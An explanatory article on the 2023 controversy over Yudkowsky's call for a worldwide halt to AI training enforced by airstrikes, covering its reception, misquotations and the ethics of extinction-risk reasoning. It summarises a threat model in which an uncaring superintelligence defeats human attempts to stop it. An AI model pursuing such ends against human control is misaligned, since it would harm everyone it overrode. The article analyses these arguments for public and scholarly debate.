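# Does avoiding AI extinction justify surveillance, coercion and war? The 2023 data-center strike controversy

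## What did the 2023 essay ask for, and what objection did it raise?

The data-center strike controversy is a dispute over how far governments may go to prevent AI from causing human extinction. It began on 29 March 2023, when the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published an essay in TIME magazine calling for a worldwide halt to the training of powerful AI systems. He wrote that governments should be ready to bomb a data center that violated the halt. Some readers thought the essay was frank about what a serious ban would require. Others took it as proof that a person who considers extinction the worst possible outcome can end up defending anything, including worldwide surveillance, treaties backed by force, and preventive war.

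### The pause letter and Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky was answering an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a language model, two weeks before. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included all the important developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules. The letter also asked for new regulators to track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power. It did not call for a stop to AI development in general.

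Business Insider counted 1,125 signatures on the open letter at the time, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; the total later passed 31,000. Yoshua Bengio, the founder of the Quebec research institute Mila, also signed, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). So the idea that governments might halt AI training by decree, and monitor the world's computing power during the halt, already had respectable support before Yudkowsky wrote about airstrikes. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the signatories asked for verification without explaining how it would work.

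Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI's biography, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, lists him as a founding researcher of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. In his reply to the letter, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he granted that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but he had refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

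Yudkowsky's reasons concern superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. He argued that if anyone builds such a system with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will most likely die. In his view, nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, and a superintelligence that did not care would use the world's resources for its own ends and defeat any human attempt to stop it. Engineers can ordinarily learn from a failure and try again, but the first serious failure here would kill everyone, including the builders. Yudkowsky had made the same point a year earlier in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe. He argued there that people would have to succeed at alignment on the "first critical try", though he did not claim that it was impossible for human science with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

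Yudkowsky thought six months was trivially short. The field had needed more than sixty years to get from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superintelligence safe could easily take half as long, or about thirty years. He also thought that a laboratory might cross the dangerous threshold without noticing, which makes any fixed end date arbitrary. He did not expect the laboratories to stop by themselves, because many of their researchers, he wrote, feared a catastrophe but believed that others would carry on if they quit.

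In the essay, Yudkowsky asserted that death was nearly certain more than he argued for it. He offered comparisons (a ten-year-old playing chess against a top computer program, the eleventh century at war with the twenty-first) and appealed to what many researchers expect. The comparisons illustrate what it would be like to face a hostile superintelligence, but they give no evidence that a superintelligence would be hostile or that one is near. Nearly everything he went on to propose depends on his estimate that death is nearly certain.

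### What he proposed

Each of Yudkowsky's proposals closes a gap left by the one before it. He began with an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the computations that produce AI models, with no exception for governments or their armed forces. If it were up to him, he might have exempted AI systems that solve problems in biology and never learn from internet text, but he would have dropped that exemption if it complicated matters.

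He also wanted governments to shut down all the large clusters of GPUs, the specialised chips that do most of the computation in AI training, and to cap the computing power anyone may use to train a system. The cap would fall over the years, because better algorithms let developers get the same result with less computation. He asked for immediate multinational agreements, since a national ban would only push the work abroad. Developers could still assemble chips in secret, so he asked governments to track every GPU sold.

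That leaves the country that refuses to join. If intelligence services found such a country building a cluster, Yudkowsky wrote, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." A rogue data center, in this debate, is a large site that trains AI in defiance of the international ban, whether or not its host state ever signed. The last step follows from the possibility that the host has nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky wanted diplomats to state openly that preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs. (Two days later he explained that he meant the risk of retaliation, and was not proposing that the allies use nuclear weapons first.)

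The plan depends on the strongest AI models of the 2020s needing industrial quantities of computation, and therefore large sites that inspectors can look for and aircraft can strike. It would make no sense for a technology that people could develop in a basement. Engineers measure a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them a single step of arithmetic. The largest models of 2023 took roughly 10^25 FLOP. One chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 800 years to do that many. Finishing in ninety days would take some 3,200 chips in constant communication, housed in a building with a heavy power supply and a cooling plant. Few companies in the world can make the chips.

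Enforcement would have to cover more places as the ceiling fell. If, for example, better algorithms halved the necessary computation every year, then after ten years the same ninety-day run would take about three chips instead of 3,200. Inspectors who began by monitoring industrial sites would have to monitor offices and homes. The proposal is most practical in the early years, while its targets are few and large.

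### Ruin, ranking and the use of force

The dispute depends on some ideas that are older than the essay. One is ruin, an outcome from which there is no recovery. Suppose a gambler stakes his whole fortune on every round of a game he wins 99 times out of 100. He has only about a 37 percent chance of lasting a hundred rounds, and once he loses, he can't play the later rounds, however good their odds. Probability theorists call such an end point an absorbing state, which a process can enter but not leave, and human extinction is the clearest example.

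People who agree that extinction is ruin can still disagree about how much weight it should have against other harms. One view gives it lexical priority, a term taken from the way a dictionary compares words by their second letter only if their first letters match. Any reduction in the chance of extinction, however small, then outweighs any amount of every other good. Another view compares expected values, weighing each outcome by its probability and giving it a finite size. Extinction can then be enormously bad without justifying a measure that reduces its probability only slightly and does great harm. For example, a lexical ranking would require accepting a war that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a billion, however many people it killed, while an expected-value comparison would weigh the reduction in risk against the deaths.

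The closest thing to a worked-out defence of the lexical view comes from a debate about genetically modified crops. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, reason that a harm which lasts forever is infinite, so any probability of it above zero gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. They conclude that cost-benefit analysis does not apply to ruin. But they also insist that their principle can justify only a limited set of actions. Under it, people should refrain from acts that might end in ruin, and whoever proposes such an act bears the burden of proof. A training run might be such an act, but so might an airstrike on a nuclear power, at least if the war that followed could itself end in ruin. It is therefore far from obvious that someone who accepts the principle must favour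 the strike.

Lawyers and strategists distinguish preemptive from preventive force. Preemptive force is used against an attack that is about to happen, such as by destroying enemy bombers while they are being fueled for a raid. Preventive force is used against a danger that is more distant or only possible, such as a weapons factory that will not produce anything for years. By these definitions, a strike on a half-built data center is preventive. But Yudkowsky's premises make the distinction hard to apply. If nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence, nobody can show that a particular run is the imminent threat, and waiting for proof could mean waiting too long.

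### The objection

The first critics focused on the harm the proposal could do. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* described Yudkowsky as wanting people to fear a hypothetical killing by AI more than the likelihood that his own measures would start a nuclear war. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already took extinction risk seriously, one commenter treated the essay as a reason to guard against naive utilitarianism, the habit of taking drastic action because a quick calculation of consequences favours it. Another complained that "treaty enforcement" was the wrong name for attacks on countries that had never signed the treaty. Defenders on the forum replied that diplomacy and sanctions would come before any bombing, and that smaller countries might well give way without a fight.

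Behind these complaints lies a more general argument, which does not depend on the details of airstrikes:

1. Human extinction is worse than any other outcome.
2. If an outcome is worse than any other, then whatever lowers its probability is justified.
3. Worldwide surveillance, coercion of unwilling states, and war can lower the probability that AI causes extinction.
4. Therefore surveillance, coercion and war are justified.
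5. That conclusion is unacceptable, so at least one of the claims that lead to it must be false.

Philosophers call this form of argument a *reductio ad absurdum*. A critic accepts an opponent's premises, derives something intolerable from them, and leaves the opponent to resolve the problem. The logic is sound, but it doesn't identify the false premise, and people who agree that something has gone wrong disagree about which premise to reject.

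The step from "worst" to "justifies whatever lowers its probability" is the most open to objection. Losing a leg is worse than losing a finger, but nobody infers that a person should give up all ten fingers for a slightly smaller chance of losing the leg. The inference requires lexical priority, meaning that preventing the worst outcome always comes first, or something close to it. It is hard to tell from the essay whether Yudkowsky relied on this. He placed preventing extinction above preventing nuclear war, which sounds lexical, but he asked the allies to run only "some risk" of that war, which sounds like weighing. If death is nearly certain under current policy, both methods can recommend the same drastic measures, but their recommendations diverge as the probability falls. One commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* judged the plan by that probability,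 writing that it made sense to him for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe above 99 percent but was "absolutely insane" for someone who puts it below 20.

A critic can also set the ethics aside and argue that the measures would not work. Another commenter, who was himself afraid of AI, thought that bombing Chinese data centers would kill people sooner and more certainly than AI would. Someone whose estimate of the danger is far outside the range of other experts' estimates also has some reason to distrust it before acting on it. A participant in the same discussion made this point but then softened it, because Yudkowsky was advising governments, which would also hear from other experts.

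Fewer people deny that extinction is the worst outcome, but someone might think that permanent tyranny, or a future of immense and endless suffering, would be worse. This matters for the proposals because a worldwide surveillance system built to stop AI could lead to permanent tyranny.

Finally, a defender can accept a version of the conclusion and deny that it is absurd. Every law is ultimately backed by force, and one forum reader asked whether a state that stayed out of the treaty banning biological weapons and then openly built them wouldn't expect a response, possibly including military action. A defender who argues this way has to give up "whatever lowers its probability" and accept limits. The later debate relies mostly on two limits. Proportionality requires that a measure do no more harm than it can be expected to prevent. Legitimacy concerns who may decide on force and use it, which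 is separate from whether the force would do any good.

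## Did the essay call for nuclear war or for violence?

People who argue about Yudkowsky's essay often disagree about what it proposed. Some think he wanted governments to use nuclear weapons, or threaten to use them first, against countries that kept training AI. Others think he wanted non-nuclear strikes on countries that signed the ban and then cheated. He may instead have meant non-nuclear strikes on countries that never signed. Some critics hold that, whatever he asked of governments, he was encouraging individuals to attack the AI industry.

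### The reception in 2023

Fox News correspondent Peter Doocy asked the White House about the essay within days of its publication, but he did not ask about airstrikes. He cited Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether it was as crazy as it sounded. She laughed and said that the administration had "a comprehensive process in place." Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* dates the exchange to Thursday, the day after publication, while Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling About Slaughter*, which treated it as comedy, dates it to Friday. The Fox report mentions the demand for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium but not how anyone would enforce it. The Biden administration therefore took no public position on the airstrike passage, which later caused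 most of the controversy.

Vice reported that Yudkowsky wanted the world to threaten to nuke countries that would not stop their research, and that he thought the great powers should not stop short of a full nuclear exchange. It also quoted the relevant passages accurately, so readers could check its summary against them. Vice imagined the United States and China bombing each other's data centers, and argued that a strike on a site in San Antonio would mean war. This example fits the essay poorly because Yudkowsky wanted both countries to be part of the ban.

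The technology site Futurism described a ban that governments would enforce by airstrike and did not mention nuclear weapons. It wrote of punishing anyone who "violates these future anti-AI sanctions," which blurs the difference between a country that breaks its promise and a country that never made one. It also summed up Yudkowsky's position in its own words as shutting AI down "by any means necessary," which suggests a much less limited plan than the one he set out.

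On the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic wrote that Yudkowsky was calling for "literal nuclear strikes and great power war." A defender answered that Yudkowsky was proposing a policy backed by whatever force it needed, "plausibly including nuclear," but withdrew those words after Yudkowsky explained himself. Another reader took "rogue datacenter" to mean one run by a reckless private group or a terrorist cell. Someone else pointed out that the group's computers would still be in some country, unless it worked from a ship in international waters, and that bombing them would be an attack on that country's sovereignty.

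The argument on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, was mostly about the word "violence." One commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* argued that the essay did not call for violence, because treaties with clear terms generally make shooting less likely. Another replied that it was "absolutely a call for violence," since the target was a country that had not agreed to anything, and compared the proposal to a robber's "Your money or your life." A third said it advocated preemptive war, much like advocating the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Someone objected that a missile strike on one compound is not a war.

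These commenters didn't entirely agree about which acts Yudkowsky was advocating, though one of them said they did and that the argument was only over what to call them. A reader who was defending the essay accepted that it involved a willingness to use nuclear weapons, which Yudkowsky soon denied.

In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed airstrikes on data centers and nuclear war among the extreme measures that people afraid of AI were demanding. He too read the proposal as a call for nuclear war, or at least did not distinguish wanting a nuclear war from risking one. He mainly objected to the reasoning, arguing that if nobody can rule out a future catastrophe, a precautionary attitude can be used to demand a great deal of violence and death to prevent it. This objection would also apply to a more accurate description of the proposal.

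### What the wording supports

Yudkowsky wanted governments to be willing to bomb a data center in "a country outside the agreement," meaning one that never signed it. A defender who describes this as enforcement against countries that break their word leaves out the part that many critics object to.

The essay never mentions a country that signs the treaty and then breaks it. Most readers will assume that the policy covers this case, since an alliance prepared to bomb a country that never signed would hardly spare a signatory that cheated. Yudkowsky's phrase about the moratorium "being violated" may also have led people to think of treaty members, because normally only a party to an agreement can violate it. But he wanted the moratorium to apply to the whole world, so in his sense a country could violate it without having joined.

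No sentence in the essay calls for using nuclear weapons. The closest is the demand that nuclear-armed allies accept "some risk of nuclear exchange," and accepting a risk normally means accepting a chance of something one would rather avoid, as a surgeon accepts that a patient may die. Still, the wording doesn't rule out nuclear first use. Yudkowsky did not specify conventional weapons or say which side would start the exchange, and in the same sentence he ranked preventing extinction above preventing a full nuclear exchange. He also did not say what the allies would do about a data center too deep underground for conventional bombs.

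TIME's artwork probably encouraged readers to think the essay called for nuclear war. According to a commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, the magazine illustrated the essay with yellow circuits forming a mushroom cloud on a red background.

The text gives the least support to the idea that Yudkowsky was inciting individuals. Only governments use or threaten force in the passage, and one person's attack on one building would do nothing for a plan that has to work everywhere at once. People who call the essay incitement may mean that it could lead to attacks whatever its author intended. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted in 2023 that this kind of message would lead to terrorism against GPU clusters or people who work on AI. Another replied that public discussion of a danger should not stop because it might make the people involved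 more worried about security. Quoting the essay can't settle this disagreement about its effects.

### What Yudkowsky said he meant

Yudkowsky answered the critics on Twitter in the days after publication. He said he had meant the risk of nuclear retaliation, and that the allies should destroy a dangerous data center even if the country hosting it had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He still thought the taboo against using nuclear weapons first made sense.

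Yudkowsky blamed the belief that his essay called for nuclear war on people who had told others it did. A LessWrong reader who passed on this explanation doubted it and thought some forum members had probably formed the same impression on their own by reading quickly.

The explanation rules out nuclear first use, but it does less to address the fear of nuclear war. If the allies bomb a nuclear-armed country with conventional weapons and it retaliates with nuclear ones, its leaders will have broken the nuclear taboo, but the cities will still be destroyed. Vice's argument that bombing a nuclear power would start a war applies whether the attacker's bombs are nuclear or conventional.

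Yudkowsky agreed with his critics that most international agreements bind only the countries that sign them, and that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to declare that it would strike a country outside the treaty. He mentioned one precedent, Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor. But he thought the plan needed such a threat, because if every country had to join voluntarily, a single refusal would defeat it. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan. He wrote that he had spent twenty years trying to make other options available, and that he now expected everyone to die.

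Yudkowsky also explained why he had wanted the threat made openly. In his example, the United States, Britain and China believe a large training run might kill everyone, while Russia does not and starts to build a site. Russia announces that it will answer any strike with nuclear weapons and assumes the allies will back down. But the allies fear the data center more than the retaliation, so they strike. Because Russia misjudged its opponents, it must now carry out its threat or abandon it. If the allies had said early on what they believed and what they would do, Russia might never have built the site. Yudkowsky thought both world wars had started because of this kind of unclarity. He added that the allies should be explicit even if their fear of AI was mistaken, because they would still act on it.

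This is a good argument against vague threats, but a weaker one for the claim that clear threats will keep the peace. Russia might understand the allies and still build, because it considered the site vital or expected that giving way once would invite more demands. The allies would then find it harder to back down because they had committed themselves in public. Yudkowsky's own essay was also ambiguous about nuclear weapons, the subject on which he most wanted governments to be clear.

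### The dispute over misquotation

Three years later, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky complained that some of the people who want faster AI development had invented quotations. They quoted him as calling for "bombing datacenters," words he had not used, and "nuking datacenters," which he had never proposed. He explained that TIME had given him only one day to write the essay, but he thought he had phrased the sentence about data-center strikes carefully enough to be clear even out of context. When he challenged people about the false quotations, they told him the difference was unimportant, and he answered that it must be important if they were willing to lie about it.

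The quotation about nuking is false because it turns a conventional strike into a nuclear one. The one about bombing data centers is harder to judge. An airstrike on a data center is a bombing, so the phrase describes the act fairly, though it shouldn't appear in quotation marks. But it omits the words "be willing" and "rogue," so a reader can't tell that the bombing depends on a worldwide ban and a country that defies it. Someone who hears only that Yudkowsky wants to bomb data centers might think he supports truck bombings by individuals, which is the impression he was trying to prevent.

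Yudkowsky's charge of lying may be true of people who kept using a false quotation after he had corrected them, but it doesn't explain everyone who got him wrong. Vice and Futurism both quoted the airstrike sentence correctly, and Vice's mistake was in its summary. The person on the Effective Altruism Forum who thought nuclear weapons might be included was defending him.

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* also gives Yudkowsky's reasons for mentioning airstrikes. He wanted the treaty to be enforced, unlike some that exist only on paper. He also expected that if he left enforcement out, the same critics would call him too naive to have thought of it.

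His new example was North Korea, which he said had about fifty nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built a data center that nobody could monitor, he thought diplomats should tell it that it was terrifying the United States and China. They should also warn that the two countries would destroy the site with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. If North Korea refused, the two countries should strike. He doubted that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, because that would end badly for North Korea, but he thought the possibility should not stop the strike.

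Unlike the 2023 essay, this version puts diplomacy first, names the type of weapon and says who would use a nuclear weapon first. It is also a favourable case for him, because North Korea would face two far stronger powers acting together, whereas Russia, his example in 2023, has an arsenal that could destroy any country that attacked it.

### Alioto, Shapira and the countries that never signed

In April 2026, days after an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, John Alioto and Liron Shapira debated whether the essay was violent rhetoric. Alioto, an AI engineer who had worked at Microsoft and Google, said that it was. Shapira, who shares Yudkowsky's fears and hosts the programme Doom Debates, disagreed. Alioto also said that the essay had helped to create the situation, but he did not hold Shapira responsible for other people's crimes. Both men condemned lawless violence.

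Shapira argued in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* that force is the last resort behind any rule a government seriously means to enforce. A strict treaty would involve no violence unless somebody broke it. If a proposal of this kind is a call for violence, then so is a proposal for almost any criminal law. One of the LessWrong commenters had accepted that consequence in 2023, writing that someone who wants the death penalty for people who leave Islam is calling for violence against them, even if the penalty is made law. On his usage, the essay is a call for violence, but so are many things that most people support, so the proposal isn't wrong just because the label fits it.

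Alioto's better objection was that Shapira had misstated Yudkowsky's position. Shapira described his own position as airstrikes against a violator of an "international democratically voted on treaty." Alioto was right, because Yudkowsky wrote of a country outside the agreement and his essay doesn't mention a vote. Alioto and Shapira then discussed the lack of any exemption for non-signatories.

An exemption for non-signatories wouldn't obviously make the proposal more like ordinary law. Criminal law binds a burglar whether or not he agreed to it, and a ban on dangerous AI that applied only to volunteers would let any country leave when it liked. Shapira's comparison holds to that extent. But the burglar lives under a legislature and courts with recognised authority over him, whereas a treaty gets its authority mainly from the consent of the states that join. Its members therefore can't simply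 claim police authority when they bomb an outsider. They need some other source of authority, which the essay doesn't identify.

The history of arms control gives some support to both sides. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* argued that states had rarely used force over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons, and that its legality was very doubtful when they did. He added that nobody had seriously suggested risking nuclear war to prevent a violation. Another replied that governments had long kept airstrikes on uranium enrichment plants among their options, even though a new nuclear state creates nothing like a ten percent risk of human extinction. If that comparison is right, it could justify going further than arms control has gone, but the proposal would still not be normal. Shapira called force as a last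 resort "standard for any governance proposal," whereas Yudkowsky admitted that using it against a non-signatory would be extraordinary.

In a separate debate with Shapira, Steven Balik defended calling Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist." That accusation goes well beyond Alioto's point about non-signatories, and the essay's wording doesn't support it nearly as well.

### Was the phrasing a mistake?

Some readers who shared Yudkowsky's fears wished that he had written the passage differently or left it out. One LessWrong commenter reported that people inside a leading AI laboratory mostly thought he came across as "an unhinged lunatic." The commenter wrote that ordinary people don't respond well to calls to drop bombs, even if the conclusion follows perfectly from the premises. This is one person's impression of one unnamed laboratory, but the worry was common. A member of the Effective Altruism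 Forum expected the essay to damage the field's credibility with people who took alignment seriously and also wanted AI to improve the world.

Others approved of the bluntness. They thought years of careful messaging had achieved little, or that an extreme demand might win support for more moderate groups. One forum member showed the essay to four friends who had no connection to AI. One friend concluded that it made sense to slow AI development drastically. Another favoured safeguards but found the essay overwrought and thought its argument skipped steps. The friends' reactions were milder than the laboratory's, though four people are too few to generalise from.

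The passage seems to have drawn attention away from the rest of the essay. Shapira, who defends the essay, says people remember only the quotation about airstrikes. The White House exchange, as Fox News reported it, was about extinction and did not need that quotation to get attention. If Yudkowsky had left the sentence out, fewer people might still be discussing the essay, but more of the discussion might be about his warning.

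Alioto and Shapira considered whether Yudkowsky should have written "strong deterrent" instead of naming airstrikes. That would have alarmed fewer readers, but it would also have left foreign governments to guess what the allies would do, which Yudkowsky considered dangerous. He could have prevented the nuclear misreading without being less explicit by writing "conventional airstrike" and adding that the nuclear risk came from the other side's retaliation. Neither change would have answered the people who objected to bombing a country that had never signed.

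## If extinction is the worst outcome, is anything that might prevent it justified?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002), twenty-one years before Yudkowsky did, that states might have to attack a country to prevent human extinction. His example was a different technology. Philosophers have since disagreed about whether this reasoning has any limit. Much of the disagreement is about how to compare the danger of doing nothing with the danger of the remedy.

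### Bostrom's last resort

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. This definition also covers outcomes short of extinction, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. He thought trial and error was futile against such risks.

His example was molecular nanotechnology. Suppose a laboratory builds an assembler, a device that can construct a wide range of tiny structures, and designs for self-replicating machines that could destroy the biosphere are already on the internet. Defences will take much longer to develop, and other laboratories will soon have assemblers too. Bostrom wanted states to restrict the technology and monitor it thoroughly until the defences were ready. They would first put pressure on any country that refused to join. If that failed, they would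 use or threaten force to make it join.

Bostrom thought the danger would override the usual prohibition on violating another country's sovereignty. He counted the mere decision to develop the technology without adequate regulation as an act of aggression, because it would endanger the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He called a strike on such a country preemptive, but by the usual definitions it would be preventive, because the country need not be planning an attack.

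He also said that the attackers should use no more force than they need to reduce the threat to an acceptable level, and should perhaps compensate the country's people, many of whom would bear little or no responsibility. He was describing an extreme case, in which failing to act would lead to catastrophe "with high probability."

Yudkowsky's plan closely resembles this one, since both include monitoring, a country that won't sign, and the argument that waiting for proof could be fatal. But Bostrom did not apply the argument to AI. He listed badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity might end, yet he thought superintelligence was worth having early because it would help people deal with other dangers. So a person can accept preventive force in principle and still doubt that AI justifies it.

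### How much worse is extinction?

*Existential Risks* also contains a rule Bostrom named maxipok: maximise the probability of an "okay outcome," meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Read literally, the rule gives this goal absolute priority over all others, but Bostrom called it a rule of thumb and wrote that there are clearly other moral aims. He repeated the rule and the caveat in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013).

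The arithmetic in the later paper makes the caveat harder to maintain. Bostrom supposed that Earth would stay habitable for another billion years and could support at least a billion people at a time. If each person lives for about a century, that makes 10^16 future lives, or more than a million for every person alive today. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save a hundred million lives on average. Bostrom got far larger numbers by including space colonies and minds that run on computers. For simplicity, he assumed that a life has the same value whether or not the person already exists, and someone who rejects this assumption can reject the numbers too.

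He took part of his reasoning from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would end human history. The second war is only slightly worse than the first if extinction matters just because of the people it kills, but there is almost no limit to how much worse it could be if extinction also matters because of everyone who might have lived later.

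### Infinite harm and lexical priority

Taleb and colleagues, who treat ruin as an infinite harm, give a similar reason. They argue that destroying a whole system is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it, because the system then has no future. They also write that "we must do everything we can to avoid the catastrophe." Yudkowsky's critics find this claim alarming, but it is much less so in context, because Taleb and colleagues' principle is mainly about which risks people should not create.

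Treating extinction as infinitely bad is also of little help in choosing between options that all carry some risk of it. Suppose an AI project has a 0.001 chance of ending humanity, while a war to stop it has a 0.0005 chance. The expected harm is infinite in both cases, so by this measure neither option is worse.

Philosophers have developed a model called lexical utility that avoids this problem. It gives every outcome two scores. The first score is −1 if the outcome is a catastrophe and 0 if it isn't, and the second score measures ordinary costs and benefits. The decision-maker averages each score over the possible outcomes, weighting them by probability, to get EU₁ and EU₂. Option B is better than option A if

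EU₁(B) > EU₁(A), or EU₁(B) = EU₁(A) and EU₂(B) > EU₂(A).

EU₁ is the negative of the probability of catastrophe, so the decision-maker picks the option with the lowest chance of catastrophe and considers everything else only to break a tie. In the example, the war is the better option under this rule because its chance of catastrophe is 0.0005, compared with 0.001 for the alternative. *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023) extends the model to several catastrophic risks and works out the best way to divide resources among them. This answers the complaint that people who put catastrophe first have no rational way to choose between catastrophes.

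Like any lexical ranking, the model lets even a tiny difference in the probability of extinction outweigh every other consideration, and this weakness is hard to repair. If a government ignored differences smaller than, say, one in a million, a difference just below that threshold would count for nothing, while one just above it would outweigh five billion deaths. If the government left the threshold vague, it might accept a long series of profitable risks, each too small to worry about, and end up with a total risk that it would have refused at the start.

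Some defenders of the model recommend it as an approximation when nobody knows the probabilities well enough to weigh everything precisely. That may be reasonable for deciding whether to restrict a chemical, but it is less convincing for choosing between an AI project and a war, because the decision-maker must still know which of two small probabilities is larger.

### Häggström's case, Torres and Singer

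In 2016, the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström imagined a leader who takes Bostrom's arithmetic seriously. The leader learns that someone in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, but nobody knows who or where the person is. The leader might conclude that he should destroy Germany with nuclear weapons. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is existential risk a useless category* quoted Häggström to show that concern about extinction could lead people to do harm, as well as to neglect other problems.

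If the leader counts only people who are alive today, a one-in-a-million chance of losing 8.2 billion lives is an expected loss of 8,200. Destroying Germany would kill about 80 million people, so the attack would be monstrous by this calculation as well as by common sense. But if he counts 10^16 future lives, the expected loss from the weapon is ten billion lives, and the attack seems worth it. He can reach this conclusion without giving lexical priority to preventing extinction or treating extinction as an infinite harm.

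Émile Torres, a former visiting scholar at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, made Häggström's worry part of a wider attack on longtermism, the view that making the very far future go well matters most. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), Torres asked whether any means would be off limits if the end were an astronomically large and happy population. Torres noted that Bostrom had defended preemptive violence and a global surveillance system as options. Torres also warned that political leaders who acted on such reasoning could commit genocide.

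Peter Singer (2021), in *The Hinge of History*, agreed that the reasoning could be used to justify almost anything, and credited Torres with the point. The concession is notable because Singer is a utilitarian and has no general objection to adding up lives. He compared the longtermists' goal with Marx's vision of communism, which Lenin and Stalin used to justify their crimes, and with the Nazis' thousand-year Reich. He did not suggest that anyone now making the argument would condone atrocities, but he pointed out that Marx had never contemplated a regime that would terrorise people in his name. Torres's *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change* (2022), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, then quoted Singer's warning in support. Someone who reads the two critics separately might therefore mistake one argument for two independent ones.

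Singer's examples show that leaders can use the promise of a glorious future to excuse terrible crimes, but they don't show that the underlying reasoning is wrong. Leaders have also excused crimes with much more modest goals, such as protecting a border. Singer advised choosing ways of reducing extinction risk that also benefit people in the near future, such as relieving poverty and improving education. This seems sensible when such options exist, but improving education won't prevent someone from training a dangerous AI system.

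*Response to Torres The Case Against Longtermism* answers that destroying Germany is a classic objection to every form of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results, and that a person can care about the far future without holding any of these theories. That is fair, but the objection still counts even though it applies to many theories. The response adds that real risks may be far larger than one in a million. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century and suggests that good policies might reduce the risk by 1 to 10 percent. With numbers like these, nobody has to base a policy on a tiny probability, but larger probabilities also make drastic measures easier to justify.

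### A test with numbers

Let *p* be the chance that an AI project ends humanity if nobody interferes, and let *s* be the share of that risk that a measure such as an airstrike removes. The measure has a probability *q* of starting a nuclear war. The war has a probability *r* of ending humanity, and if it doesn't, it kills *N* people. Finally, let *V* be the loss from extinction, counted in lives. The measure passes an expected-value comparison if

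*psV* > *q*[(1 − *r*)*N* + *rV*].

The left side is the loss the measure is expected to prevent, and the right side is the loss it is expected to cause. This simple version leaves out deaths from the strike itself and the benefits of AI the world would give up, both of which count against the measure.

The inputs here are illustrative, because nobody has reliable values for them. Suppose *p* is 0.01, *s* is 0.1, *q* is 0.05 and *r* is 0.01. Let *N* be five billion, assuming the war is large enough to cause famine around the world, and let *V* be 8.2 billion, roughly the present population. The measure then prevents an expected loss of about 8 million lives and causes one of about 252 million, so it fails by a factor of about thirty. With the other inputs unchanged, it would pass only if the war killed fewer than about 83 million people.

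Someone who applies the lexical rule ignores *N* and compares only the two chances of extinction. The measure removes a risk of *ps*, or 0.001, and adds a risk of *qr*, or 0.0005, so it passes. That person would accept a one-in-twenty chance of a war that kills billions to lower the risk of extinction by 0.05 percentage points.

The two methods give more similar results as *V* grows. With the other inputs unchanged, the measure also passes the expected-value comparison once *V* exceeds about 495 billion lives. That is about sixty times the present population, but only one twenty-thousandth of Bostrom's 10^16. When *V* is very large, the deaths of people alive today hardly affect the result, which depends almost entirely on whether *ps* is greater than *qr*. A person who counts enough future lives will therefore make nearly the same choices as someone who accepts lexical priority. The table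 below shows the results for different values of *p*, *s* and *V*, with the other inputs unchanged.

| *p* | *s* | *V* (lives) | Expected loss prevented | Expected loss caused | Expected-value comparison | Lexical rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 8.2 billion | 8.2 million | 252 million | fails | passes |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 trillion | 1 billion | 748 million | passes | passes |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 8.2 billion | 0.8 million | 252 million | fails | fails |
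| 0.9 | 0.5 | 8.2 billion | 3.7 billion | 252 million | passes | passes |

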